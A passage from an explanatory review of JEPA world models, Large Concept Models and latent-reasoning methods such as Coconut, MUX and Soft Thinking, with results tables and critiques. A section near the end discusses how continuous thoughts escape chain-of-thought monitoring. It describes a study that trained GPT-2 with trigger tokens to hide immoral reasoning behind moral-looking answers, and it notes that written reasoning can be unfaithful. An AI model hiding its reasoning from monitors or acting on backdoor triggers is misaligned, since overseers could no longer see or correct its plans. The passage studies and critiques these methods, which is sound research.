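and the planner rejects any sequence that crosses the area, however close to the goal it ends. This check happens before the agent moves, which is a large part of the appeal for safety. It works only if the predictions are accurate and the encodings contain what $g$ needs to measure. LeWorldModel's own planner has no constraints and minimizes only the distance to the goal.

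### LeWorldModel's results

For Push-T, Maes and colleagues trained their system on 20,000 recordings of expert play, without rewards or labels. They tested it from 50 starting positions, allowing up to 50 moves to reach a goal that was reachable within 25. The table compares its average success rate over three training runs with the results of two earlier systems that also predict representations.

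| System | How it avoids collapse | Success on Push-T |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | One extra loss term | 96% |
| DINO-WM | Frozen encoder, trained earlier on about 124 million images | 92% |
| PLDM | Six extra loss terms | 78% |

The top two differ by only two of the 50 test cases, which is less than the effect of some training settings. Without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the predictor during training, LeWorldModel's success rate fell to 78%, the same as PLDM's. When both planned with a different search method, LeWorldModel scored 84% and PLDM 80%. DINO-WM did slightly better on a three-dimensional task with a robot arm and a cube, and both rivals did better on the simplest task, moving a dot between two rooms. LeWorldModel's clearest advantage is speed. It planned in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM.

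One experiment tests whether leaving out detail helps. Maes and colleagues added a loss term that required the encodings to reproduce the image, and success on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%, though results varied a lot between training runs. They suggest the term makes the model keep visual details that don't matter for control. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer some theoretical support in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*. They derive a bound that links a JEPA's training error to how much worse its plans are than the best ones. In their experiments, predicting representations was more robust than predicting inputs when observations were unpredictable.

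Probes show which constraints a planner could enforce. On Push-T, a linear probe's estimates of the block's position correlated at 0.986 with the true values. On the cube task, the correlation was 0.997 for the cube's position but only 0.06 for its rotation about the vertical axis, and a non-linear probe raised the correlation for rotation only to 0.16. A planner might therefore be able to enforce a constraint such as "keep the cube out of this corner", but it could not enforce "don't turn the cube".

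The encodings also reflect some physical regularities. Maes and colleagues compared the model's predictions with recordings in which an object suddenly jumped to a random place or changed colour. Prediction error rose significantly after the jumps in all three environments they tested, but the rise after colour changes was smaller and not significant.

LeWorldModel's errors still compound as it feeds its predictions back into itself, so it plans only five predictions ahead, each covering five moves. Maes and colleagues list short planning horizons as a limitation.

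These results show that a small JEPA can plan in simple simulated worlds, using goals from the same recordings it trained on. They don't show that predicting tokens would have failed, because no system in the comparison does so.

Some roboticists prefer to predict the images themselves. *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* argues that video models will win in the short term because their task is unambiguous. The next frame is a fixed target, like the next token, so collapse isn't a problem. The essay accepts that predicting every pixel for minutes or hours is very hard and unnecessary.

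### Predicting whole sentences

*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues at Meta, 2024) applies a similar idea to text. An existing encoder, SONAR, converts each sentence into a vector, the model predicts the next vector from the earlier ones, and SONAR's decoder turns the prediction into words. Because the encoder and decoder stay fixed, the representations can't collapse, but the model also can't adapt them to its own task.

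The simplest version minimizes squared error and has the same problem as the rolling ball. If the next sentence could be "She accepted" or "She refused", the best prediction lies between their vectors, where there may be no sensible sentence. On web text, its predictions were closer to the true next sentence than any other version's, at a distance of 0.204, compared with 0.265 for the next best. After the decoder turned these predictions into words and the encoder turned the words back into vectors, the distance rose to 0.261, no better than the strongest alternative's.

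Versions that used diffusion did much better. Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step, so it can produce one plausible sentence instead of an average of several. Barrault and colleagues fine-tuned models of about 1.5 billion parameters to write stories and scored their coherence from 0 to 1. The squared-error version scored 0.48, and the two diffusion versions scored 0.94 and 0.97. An ordinary token model trained on the same data scored 0.98.

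They then trained a diffusion version with 7 billion parameters on 2.7 trillion tokens of text. The table compares its one-sentence summaries of news articles from the XSum data set with those from two token models of similar size. Overlap measures how much of the wording matches a human-written summary. Classifiers estimated the other two scores.

| Source of the summaries | Overlap | Fluency | Covers the main ideas |
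|---|---|---|---|
| Large Concept Model | 23.7 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Human writers | 100 | 0.99 | 0.42 |

Barrault and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may give higher scores to text written by language models. That could explain some of the gap in coverage, where even the human summaries scored below the token models', but not the gap in fluency on XSum, where the human summaries scored highest. The Large Concept Model also fell well behind Llama on documents of about 5,000 words, with an overlap of 26.9 against Llama's 37.7 when the summaries were a twentieth of the original length.

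The model trained only on English, but its best results were in other languages. This is largely because SONAR, which had learned from translations in 200 languages, gives translations of a sentence similar vectors. In a multilingual news test, the model's overlap averaged 20.2 across the six languages that both it and Llama officially support, slightly above Llama's 19.7. It also worked in many languages that Llama doesn't officially support.

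Barrault and colleagues give several reasons why continuous prediction struggles with text. Sentences remain discrete even when vectors represent them, and a small error in a vector can completely change the decoded meaning, most often with links, references and numbers. Most sentences also occur only once in a body of text, so the model rarely gets a second example of the same target, whereas common tokens appear millions of times in a token model's training. Next-token training also raises the probability of the right token and lowers that of all others, which helps when only one answer is correct, as in maths or code, and diffusion has no equivalent. InfoQ (2025) quotes Meta as saying there is "still a long path to reach the performance of current flagship LLMs".

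Later projects have kept the larger units but restored some of what the original design gave up. *SONAR-LLM* still predicts sentence vectors, but it replaces diffusion with training on the likelihood of the resulting text, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) makes the larger units discrete. Its model, ConceptLM, adds layers that work on a shortened sequence of these units, and its advantage over a comparable token model grew as the training texts got longer. So a model can predict something more abstract than a token without predicting a continuous vector.

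The case for continuous vectors is stronger when the input includes more than text. Qiu reports in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* that V-LCM, a Large Concept Model extended to images and video, matched leading vision-language models at captioning and answering questions, and beat them in 61 of 62 languages.

### Steps between tokens and representations

Dubois argues that language models are a special case of world models, so he rejects the choice between the two. He defines a world model by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a starting distribution. A language model fits this definition if the state is the text so far, the only action is to add a token, and the rule is to append that token to the text.

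The definition is consistent, but an untrained network that picks tokens at random also satisfies it, so meeting the definition doesn't show that a model has learned anything. Appending a token requires no knowledge, as Dubois notes, and everything the model has learned goes into choosing the token. LeCun's claim is about the state of the physical world, such as where the cup is, and only tests of what a model has learned can show whether it represents that state.

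Dubois's other claim is more useful. He places existing training methods on a spectrum from next-token prediction to JEPA.

| What the model predicts | Training data | Benefit reported |
|---|---|---|
| The next token | Text | – |
| The next several tokens | Text | 15% gain on a coding test |
| A summary of the text to come | Text | Better maths and reasoning at 3 to 8 billion parameters |
| Its own next internal state | Text | Better planning, and up to 3.3 times faster generation |
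| The encoding of the next observation after an action (JEPA) | Observations paired with actions | Planning by search |

The walker on a line shows why even the second row, which still predicts only tokens, might help. Merging positions 3 and 4 doesn't increase the loss on the next token, but the chance that the move after next is "right" is 1/3 from position 3 and 2/9 from position 4. If a model also has to predict that later move, merging the two positions increases its loss immediately.

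The large gap in the spectrum is at the last row. Dubois estimates about 10⁹ samples that pair an observation with an action and its result, compared with 10¹³ tokens of text. This estimate and LeCun's claim that the world offers more data than text can both be true, because ordinary video is plentiful but rarely records which action caused what.

The gap also has more to do with actions than with representations. Maes and colleagues describe JEPAs, such as V-JEPA, that are trained on unlabelled video to predict the encodings of hidden patches. This training requires no record of actions, which a system needs only when it has to plan. Maes and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap by training a model to infer the action from the images before and after it.

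Dubois also argues that JEPAs for images and video move back toward tokens, because they cut their input into patches. But patches aren't drawn from a vocabulary, so they lack the main property that makes tokens coarse.

### Marcus's criticism

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of both LeCun and language models, agrees that AI needs world models but doubts that a JEPA is one. In his view, a world model must hold explicit, structured knowledge about time, space, causes, people and objects, which a program can look up and reason with. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he calls JEPA "another opaque, uninterpretable neural network" and recommends combining neural networks with classical symbolic methods. He also approvingly quotes a post claiming that JEPA contains no geometry or physics and can't recover when its input differs from its training data.

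LeWorldModel is evidence against the claim about geometry, since a linear probe can find the positions of objects almost exactly. It is weaker evidence against Marcus's own point, because the probe needs labelled examples before it can find a position, and the planner compares whole vectors without looking up a fact such as "the block is left of the target". The tests also provide little evidence about unfamiliar situations, because their goals came from the training recordings. Planning on Push-T evidently doesn't require explicit facts, but legal or medical reasoning may require them.

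Marcus's criticism also applies to language models, and changing from tokens to vectors does not address it. He wants something closer to a different set of discrete symbols, with defined meanings and rules.

### Evidence from interactive games

LeCun's argument implies that models trained to predict tokens should do badly when they have to act in unfamiliar environments. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with small games that come without instructions. Players have to work out from experience what each action does and what the goal is. People can solve all the games.

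When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, which seemed to confirm LeCun's view. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With a different harness, which included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, it scored 99.9%.

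These scores are strong evidence that systems that read and write tokens can learn how a new environment responds to their actions, but weaker evidence about how they do it. A model might represent the game in its activations, or it might write down rules as it discovers them and consult its notes. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses suggests that managing the record of past moves matters a great deal, but we can't tell from the scores what the model represents internally.

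The games also don't test LeCun's first premise, because they take place on grids of coloured cells with a small set of possible actions, so tokens can describe every state exactly. A robot pushing a real block faces friction, imprecise movements and positions between cells. The scores don't isolate the effect of next-token training either, since developers also train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. A fairer test would give a token model and a JEPA the same recordings of continuous movement, with the same actions and amount of computation, and compare their plans.

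## Reasoning in continuous vectors instead of tokens

A JEPA removes tokens from the training target. Other designs remove them from the reasoning by passing a vector from one step to the next instead of writing each step out. The usual argument for this is that a vector can carry more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000). The vector the model computes it from might have 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, which can hold 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as many. Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *MUX*, argue that each written step passes on only one piece of a word. A survey by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *The Latent Space*, adds that most written tokens only keep the text coherent.

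### What a sampled token blocks

The comparison is misleading because attention also passes information forward. In a 32-layer model, attention at each position can draw on 32 vectors from every earlier position, which together hold up to 2.1 million bits. If the program always picks the most likely token, the token adds no information, because the activations already determine it.

Generating a token helps because the token enters the network at the first layer, while attention passes results only upward through the layers. If each step of a calculation takes two layers, a 32-layer model can chain 16 steps, no matter how many positions it has. To take a seventeenth step, the model needs a token to carry a result from a late layer back to layer 1.

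*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which models wrote meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. The extra positions helped with problems that split into many parallel parts, but they didn't extend what the models could compute in the way that written reasoning does.

### What written steps add

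Suppose a ball starts under the first of five cups, and a list gives the swaps: 1 with 3, then 3 with 5. The ball ends under cup 5. If the two swaps were reversed, it would end under cup 3. The walker on a line was easier to follow because its position depended only on how many steps it took each way, which a model can count in any order.

Following the ball through long lists of swaps is as hard as any problem in the complexity class NC¹. In a single pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. TC⁰ is probably smaller than NC¹, though nobody has proved it. If it is smaller, no such transformer can follow the ball through lists of every length in a single pass.

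The task becomes easy if the model can write down its steps. After each swap it writes the number of the cup that holds the ball, and the next step needs only that number and the next swap. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier theory on how the power of a fixed-depth transformer depends on the number of written steps. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the upper limit on what the transformer can solve rises from TC⁰ to L, the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can solve the hardest problems in NC¹, such as the one with the cups. Other results show that transformers with written steps can solve some of the hardest problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but as with parity,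 training may not find them.

A cup's number is only 2.3 bits, far below a token's limit, so the benefit here comes from depth, not bandwidth. Bandwidth matters when an intermediate result, such as a set of possibilities that are still open, doesn't fit into a word or two.

### Coconut

The best-known system of this kind is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Hao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built it on GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

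A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. The model runs the question through its layers and produces a final vector $h_t$. Instead of sampling a token and looking up its embedding $e$, Coconut uses this vector as the next input:

$$\text{written reasoning: } x_{t+1} = e(\text{sampled token}) \qquad\qquad \text{Coconut: } x_{t+1} = h_t$$

The model runs again to produce a second thought, and so on for a fixed number of thoughts. Another marker then switches it back to text for the answer. Each thought carries a result from a late layer back to layer 1, so it adds depth, just as a written step does.

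Nobody knows the right vector for a thought, so Hao and colleagues began with written reasoning and removed it in stages. In an invented example, a shop has 3 boxes of 4 eggs and 5 eggs break.

| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | "3 × 4 = 12", "12 − 5 = 7", answer "7" |
| 1 | two thoughts, "12 − 5 = 7", answer "7" |
| 2 | four thoughts, answer "7" |

The loss covers only the remaining text. At stage 1, the model must work out the 12 somewhere to predict "12 − 5", but the thoughts don't have to encode "3 × 4 = 12". The model doesn't sample between thoughts, so training can trace an error in the text back through the thoughts and adjust the weights that produced them. Training is slow because $n$ thoughts require $n+1$ passes through the model, one after another.

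Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and on ProsQA, a set of puzzles they designed to require search. In ProsQA, the model is given a list of made-up rules, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus", and has to choose which of two categories someone belongs to. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | In place of the written steps | GSM8k | ProsQA |
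|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | – | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | Continuous thoughts | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same stages | Pause markers | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Same stages | Nothing | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| iCoT (removes the steps token by token) | Nothing | 30.0 | 98.2 |
| Final stage only | Continuous thoughts | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Question and answer only | Nothing | 16.5 | 76.7 |

Written reasoning was more accurate on maths, although it took 25 tokens per problem and Coconut needed only about 8 tokens and thoughts combined. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) suggests that this is because committing to a token allows precise computation, though it also risks an early mistake. In the egg problem, the 12 has to be exact, and writing it as a token guarantees that. In ProsQA, committing early can put the model on a path that doesn't reach the answer.

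Nearly all of Coconut's lead of almost 20 points on ProsQA, however, comes from its staged training rather than its continuous thoughts, since the version with pause markers did about as well. As *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) points out, that version keeps the staged training and the slots for thoughts, and removes only the feedback from one thought to the next. On GSM8k the feedback seems to help, since Coconut beat the pause-marker version by 10 points. But iCoT, which has a finer training schedule and no slots for thoughts, came within about 4 points of Coconut.

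### Several paths in one vector

Hao and colleagues attribute Coconut's success on ProsQA to searching several paths at once. In one of their examples, Alex belongs to four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. A model that writes out its reasoning has to name one of them and continue from there. The model they trained to reason this way reached a dead end and made up a rule to continue.

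Researchers tested which options a continuous thought leaves open by switching Coconut back to text after one thought and recording the probability of each category it might name next. Lempus was the most likely, at 0.33. After a second thought, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to rorpus, which follows from grimpus, so the first thought had not limited the model to lempus.

Zhu and colleagues prove that a vector can hold such a set of options. Let $u_v$ be the embedding of category $v$, and let $V_c$ be everything that can be reached from the start in at most $c$ steps. They construct a two-layer transformer whose thought after $c$ steps is

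$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

In this construction, all embeddings have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The dot product of the thought with an embedding therefore shows whether the search has reached that category. Suppose Alex's four categories lead to four more, including rorpus.

| Thought | Reached so far | Dot product with grimpus | With rorpus | With anything not reached |
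|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_0$ | Alex | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $t_1$ | Alex and 4 categories | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| $t_2$ | Alex and 8 categories | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

To get from $t_1$ to $t_2$, the model uses its first layer to copy both categories in each rule onto the marker that closes the rule, so one marker holds both grimpus and rorpus. In the second layer, an attention head compares the thought with the first category of every rule. Grimpus has a dot product of 0.45 with the thought, so the head attends to its rule and adds rorpus to the thought. Rules that start from a category outside the set get almost no attention. The neurons then remove the small leftover components and give every category in the set equal weight. After the last thought, the model compares the vector with the two possible answers and picks the one with the larger dot product.

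The theorem applies to directed graphs in general. If one of two candidate points can be reached from a starting point and the other can't, the transformer identifies the right one once it has produced more continuous thoughts than the graph's diameter, which is the greatest distance between two connected points. With written tokens, the number of steps in the best known method grows with the square of the number of points. For a graph of 100 points with a diameter of 10, that is 11 thoughts against on the order of 10,000 tokens. But nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many, and Zhu and colleagues list proving a lower bound as future work.

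Keeping all token embeddings perpendicular also requires at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, and GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions. Nearly perpendicular embeddings need fewer dimensions but cause some interference.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA puzzles of three or four steps, with one token per category. With continuous thoughts, it was almost always right. With written reasoning, it scored about 75% and a 12-layer model scored 83%. Guessing would score 50%. At the first continuous thought, the average attention score was 2.12 for rules that started from a category already reached and 0.04 for the rest. By the fourth, the model attended mostly to rules on the correct path, so the search had narrowed.

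This happened even though the training data showed only correct paths. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for a simplified two-layer transformer. How strongly the model follows the rules available at each step stays bounded during training, so it doesn't settle on one path too early.

### Whether the thoughts do the work

The simplest test is to remove the continuous thoughts. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) did this on ProsQA in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, using both pretrained models that they fine-tuned with the Coconut method and small models that they trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzle.

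| Model | With thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100% | 100% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models hardly needed their continuous thoughts to reach the answer. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues converted each thought into token probabilities, the final answer was already more probable than any other category at the first step. In a model that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next category was the most probable until the last step.

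They call this a shortcut, which could mean either that the model exploits some superficial regularity in the puzzles or that it carries out the whole search inside one forward pass. The second is plausible because, according to Zhu and colleagues, a transformer can solve graph reachability if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and ProsQA puzzles have at most six steps. Either way, the continuous thoughts contribute almost nothing, and the staged training has taught GPT-2 to solve the puzzles without written steps.

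The models trained from scratch do depend on their continuous thoughts, and their vectors showed signs of holding several options. The drop to 13.8% probably exaggerates that dependence, since guessing between two candidates would give 50%. Staged training may teach a model to name an intermediate category when it has had too few thoughts, and that answer would be scored as wrong. Widening the embeddings raised these models' accuracy much more than adding layers did, which fits a construction that needs room for many perpendicular vectors.

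Results on maths are more mixed. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared four latent methods on GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. On GSM8k, accuracy generally rose with the number of latent thoughts. But on the Llama model, CODI, which trains its latent thoughts to lead to the same final state as written reasoning, still solved about 30% of the problems with no latent thoughts.

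Cui and colleagues also added random noise more than a hundred times as large as the vectors to the vectors. Coconut's accuracy on the Llama model fell from about 34% to about 20%. The same noise applied to a written reasoning token reduced accuracy to nearly zero. So the thoughts contribute to Coconut's accuracy on maths problems, but a good part of that accuracy doesn't depend on them.

They also found that a thought can hold several candidates for a step, but that the models discarded some before exploring them properly, so the search fell short of the full breadth-first search in the theorem. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is more critical of Coconut. On two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU and HotpotQA, changing the model's thoughts had little effect on its answers, and it consistently relied on accidental patterns in the data.

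### The difficulty of training them

Unlike written reasoning steps, continuous thoughts have no correct examples to be checked against. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) distinguishes two ways to train them despite this. Outcome supervision trains the thoughts only through the final answer, so they may not correspond to steps of reasoning. Process supervision also trains them to predict or match the written steps.

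Cui and colleagues found that CoLaR, which trains each thought to match the average of several written tokens, relied on its thoughts far more than the other methods did. Without them, it scored close to zero on GSM8k and about 50% on ProsQA. But such strong supervision also reduced the variety of options a thought could hold, and that variety was the main reason to use vectors for search.

Using more thoughts doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Coconut's accuracy stayed between 31% and 34% as the number of thoughts rose from 6 to 21, while its speed-up fell from 3.1 times to 1.4 times.

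Continuous methods can trail written reasoning by much more in newer models. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects results for Qwen3-4B on an expanded version of GSM8k. The model scored 83.1% after training on written reasoning and 27.4% after training to answer directly. CoLaR reached 40.0%, but Coconut (16.9%) and CODI (7.3%) did worse than answering directly. These figures come from papers that proposed rival methods, so the researchers had less reason to tune Coconut and CODI well. Even so, the results don't suggest that the methods improve simply because the underlying model does.

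### Mixing tokens and inventing new ones

Soft Thinking requires no training. At each step it averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and uses the average as the next input. If "12" has a probability of 0.7 and "15" has 0.3, the input is 0.7 times the embedding of "12" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "15".

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. When they replaced a mixture with its most likely token, the activations barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. They conclude that the network collapses the mixture to one token within a few layers. Most mixtures were already dominated by one token. The average entropy of the weights was 0.18 nats, about the same as for a mixture of 96% and 4%. When the weights were more even, they were often split between prepositions or punctuation marks.

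MUX, the method of Suleymanzade and colleagues, trains each thought to stand for a whole written step. The target is a list of weights over the vocabulary, in which earlier tokens of the step get more weight than later ones. If each weight is half the one before, the step "3 + 3 = 6" gives these weights:

| Token | Places in the step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | first and third | 16/31 + 4/31 = 0.645 |
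| + | second | 8/31 = 0.258 |
| = | fourth | 2/31 = 0.065 |
| 6 | fifth | 1/31 = 0.032 |

No other set of places has weights that add up to 20/31, so the order can be recovered exactly. With equal weights, "3" would get 2/5 whichever two places it occupied. Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that a step of a given length can always be recovered if and only if no two sets of places have the same total weight.

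During training, the model's own output matrix converts each thought into probabilities, and the loss compares these with the target weights. When the model is in use, it skips this conversion and feeds the thought back directly. Because different steps have different targets, the loss penalizes the model if all the thoughts collapse to the same vector.

The target is lossless, but a trained model only approximates it. If the weights halve with each token, the last token of a 20-token step has a weight of about one millionth. In the example above, the result of the sum has the smallest weight, although the paper also describes a weighting that favours the end of a step. Suleymanzade and colleagues report that MUX was the best latent method in all 32 of their maths settings, across four language models. It also beat strong methods that reason in text on two search tasks.

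Chang and colleagues return to a fixed vocabulary. Their method, Discrete Latent Reasoning, renders written reasoning as an image, uses a text-recognition model to compress the image into a few vectors, and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list. Each entry becomes a new token in the language model's vocabulary, so the model can learn to write these tokens through ordinary next-token training, followed by reinforcement learning.

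They report higher accuracy than earlier latent methods on five maths benchmarks, with sequences up to 20 times shorter than the written reasoning. They also argue that the fixed entries keep small errors from building up, as bins did for the simulated planets. Each token carries less information than a continuous vector could, but it can still stand for a longer piece of written reasoning. These results suggest that written reasoning is inefficient more because it uses English words than because its tokens are discrete.

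Some designs keep ordinary text and add vectors to it. In *TYLER* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the model decides at each step whether to write a token or insert a short run of vectors. There are three types of vectors, for planning, updating the current state and reusing a procedure. With Qwen3-4B, this method averaged 65.8% on four benchmarks, compared with 56.6% for ordinary written reasoning. The fairer comparison is with a model that had the same reinforcement learning but no inserted vectors, which scored 62.7%.

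Looped models add depth by running the same layers several times before producing a token. The output of the last of these layers can feed back into the first without becoming a token or a new input. The graph reachability result suggests why this might be efficient, since the number of loops would need to grow only with the logarithm of the graph's size.

Diffusion language models also do hidden computation. They start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, and at each step they predict tokens even for blanks they don't yet fill. In *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, He, Welleck and Fried (2026) trained a version whose predictions could not draw on the other blanks. Accuracy fell from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra logic puzzles.

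### Reading a thought

Anyone can read a written chain of thought, and developers check it for signs of deception or harmful plans. The main drawback of continuous thoughts is that developers can't read them this way.

Some of the content of continuous thoughts can be recovered. Hao and colleagues converted Coconut's first thought on a maths problem into token probabilities and often found intermediate results of the calculation. MUX trains its thoughts to be readable in this way. Discrete Latent Reasoning has a separate decoder that turns its new tokens back into text. But as with any probe, the model may not use the information a decoder recovers.

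Ramjee (2026) asks in *Ulterior Motives* whether a probe could detect bad intentions in continuous thoughts. He used Coconut's method to train GPT-2 on social situations from a set of 12,000, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. Two trigger tokens in the prompt determined which reasoning and answer the model learned to produce.

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Answers in training | Moral answers in the test |
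|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| First | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| Second | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

The second row is the worrying case, because the answer looks fine despite the bad reasoning behind it. Ramjee trained linear probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second. He then tested them on prompts with only the first trigger and prompts with none, where the answers are nearly always moral. The probes' accuracy fell steadily from 89.4% at the first thought to 58.3% at the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing. He concludes that the model plans something immoral and then suppresses it, and that monitors should look at early thoughts.

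This is hard to accept as it stands because the experiment's two groups of prompts differ, in both training and testing, in whether they contain the first trigger. A probe that detected only a trace of that token would transfer just as well, and such a trace might also fade from one thought to the next. A trigger the model had learned to ignore would be a useful control. The tests of Coconut on ProsQA also leave open whether these thoughts contain any moral reasoning, since a model can learn which triggers lead to which answers without it.

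Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer. Ramjee cites studies in which models gave plausible explanations that did not match their actual reasoning, left out information that had influenced them, or justified an answer after the fact. Attention makes this possible because it lets later positions use activations whose content never appears in the text.

Written reasoning still has some value as a record because a model can only carry out a limited number of dependent steps in one pass. A longer calculation has to go through the text, even if the text doesn't make the calculation clear. With continuous thoughts or enough loops, a model could do the same calculation without writing any of it down.

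## Concepts a model holds without writing them

Ordinary language models, without continuous thoughts or extra loops, also compute things they never write. Rhyming verse is a good test of this because it is hard to write a natural line that ends in a rhyme without some idea of the rhyme beforehand.

### Planning a rhyme

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activations for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, so the planned rhyme had influenced them. However, the earlier study's evidence came from a few examples in one closed model, and its method needs days of computing even for a modestly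 sized model.

Maar and colleagues use a much simpler method. They average a model's activations at the end of 85 lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for 85 lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiply the result by 1.5. They then add this vector to the activations at one position, either the last word of a new line or the line break after it. For example, after the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma2 9B usually wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With the vector added, it was more likely to write "enduring sun and rain".

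The researchers tested ten rhyme sounds on 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of sounds, they generated 1,000 couplets per model. Models switched to the new rhyme about as often as they found a correct rhyme without intervention. Only two of the weakest rhymers, the versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B without instruction tuning, fell well short of that. The researchers picked the layer and position where the vector worked best, which may slightly inflate these results.

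A model could produce a new rhyme without planning it. The vector may only change the model's record of how the first line sounded, which the model could use when it reaches the last word of the second. Evidence for planning has to come from the second line's earlier words. Maar and colleagues therefore removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the same model complete what was left. A fragment such as "And stood for years, enduring sun and" leads to "rain" even without a first line to rhyme with. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under the intervention led to it about as often as normal ones. So the vector also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

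In Gemma2 9B, much of this influence passes through two attention heads. While the model writes the second line, they attend to the last word of the first line and the line break after it. Copying only these two heads' altered outputs into an otherwise normal run recovered between 59% and 93% of the effect in four couplets.

The same method worked on questions answered with a single noun and its article, such as "an eye" or "a heart". Adding a vector at the question mark changed both the noun and the article in all 23 models. This shows planning over a shorter distance, since the article comes directly before the noun.

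### A list of unspoken words

In the rhyme experiments, the researchers looked for content they had chosen in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to list a model's unspoken content without first choosing what to look for. The study, from Anthropic, mostly uses Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect the model's final vectors, and therefore its choice of words, both at that position and later. For a single prompt, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes this effect. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts:

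$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text and leaves the model's general tendency to produce a word. To read an activation $h_\ell$, the lens computes

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

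where $W_U$ is the model's usual output matrix and norm is the usual rescaling. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens form a readable list. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$. It finds much of the same content in later layers but works badly in earlier ones.

The lens gives every token its own direction in each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions together can describe any activation. Gurnee and colleagues define a narrower set, the J-space, as the activations that can be built by adding positive amounts of only a few token directions, usually no more than 25. Any activation can be split into two parts: its J-space part, which is the closest such sum, and a remainder.

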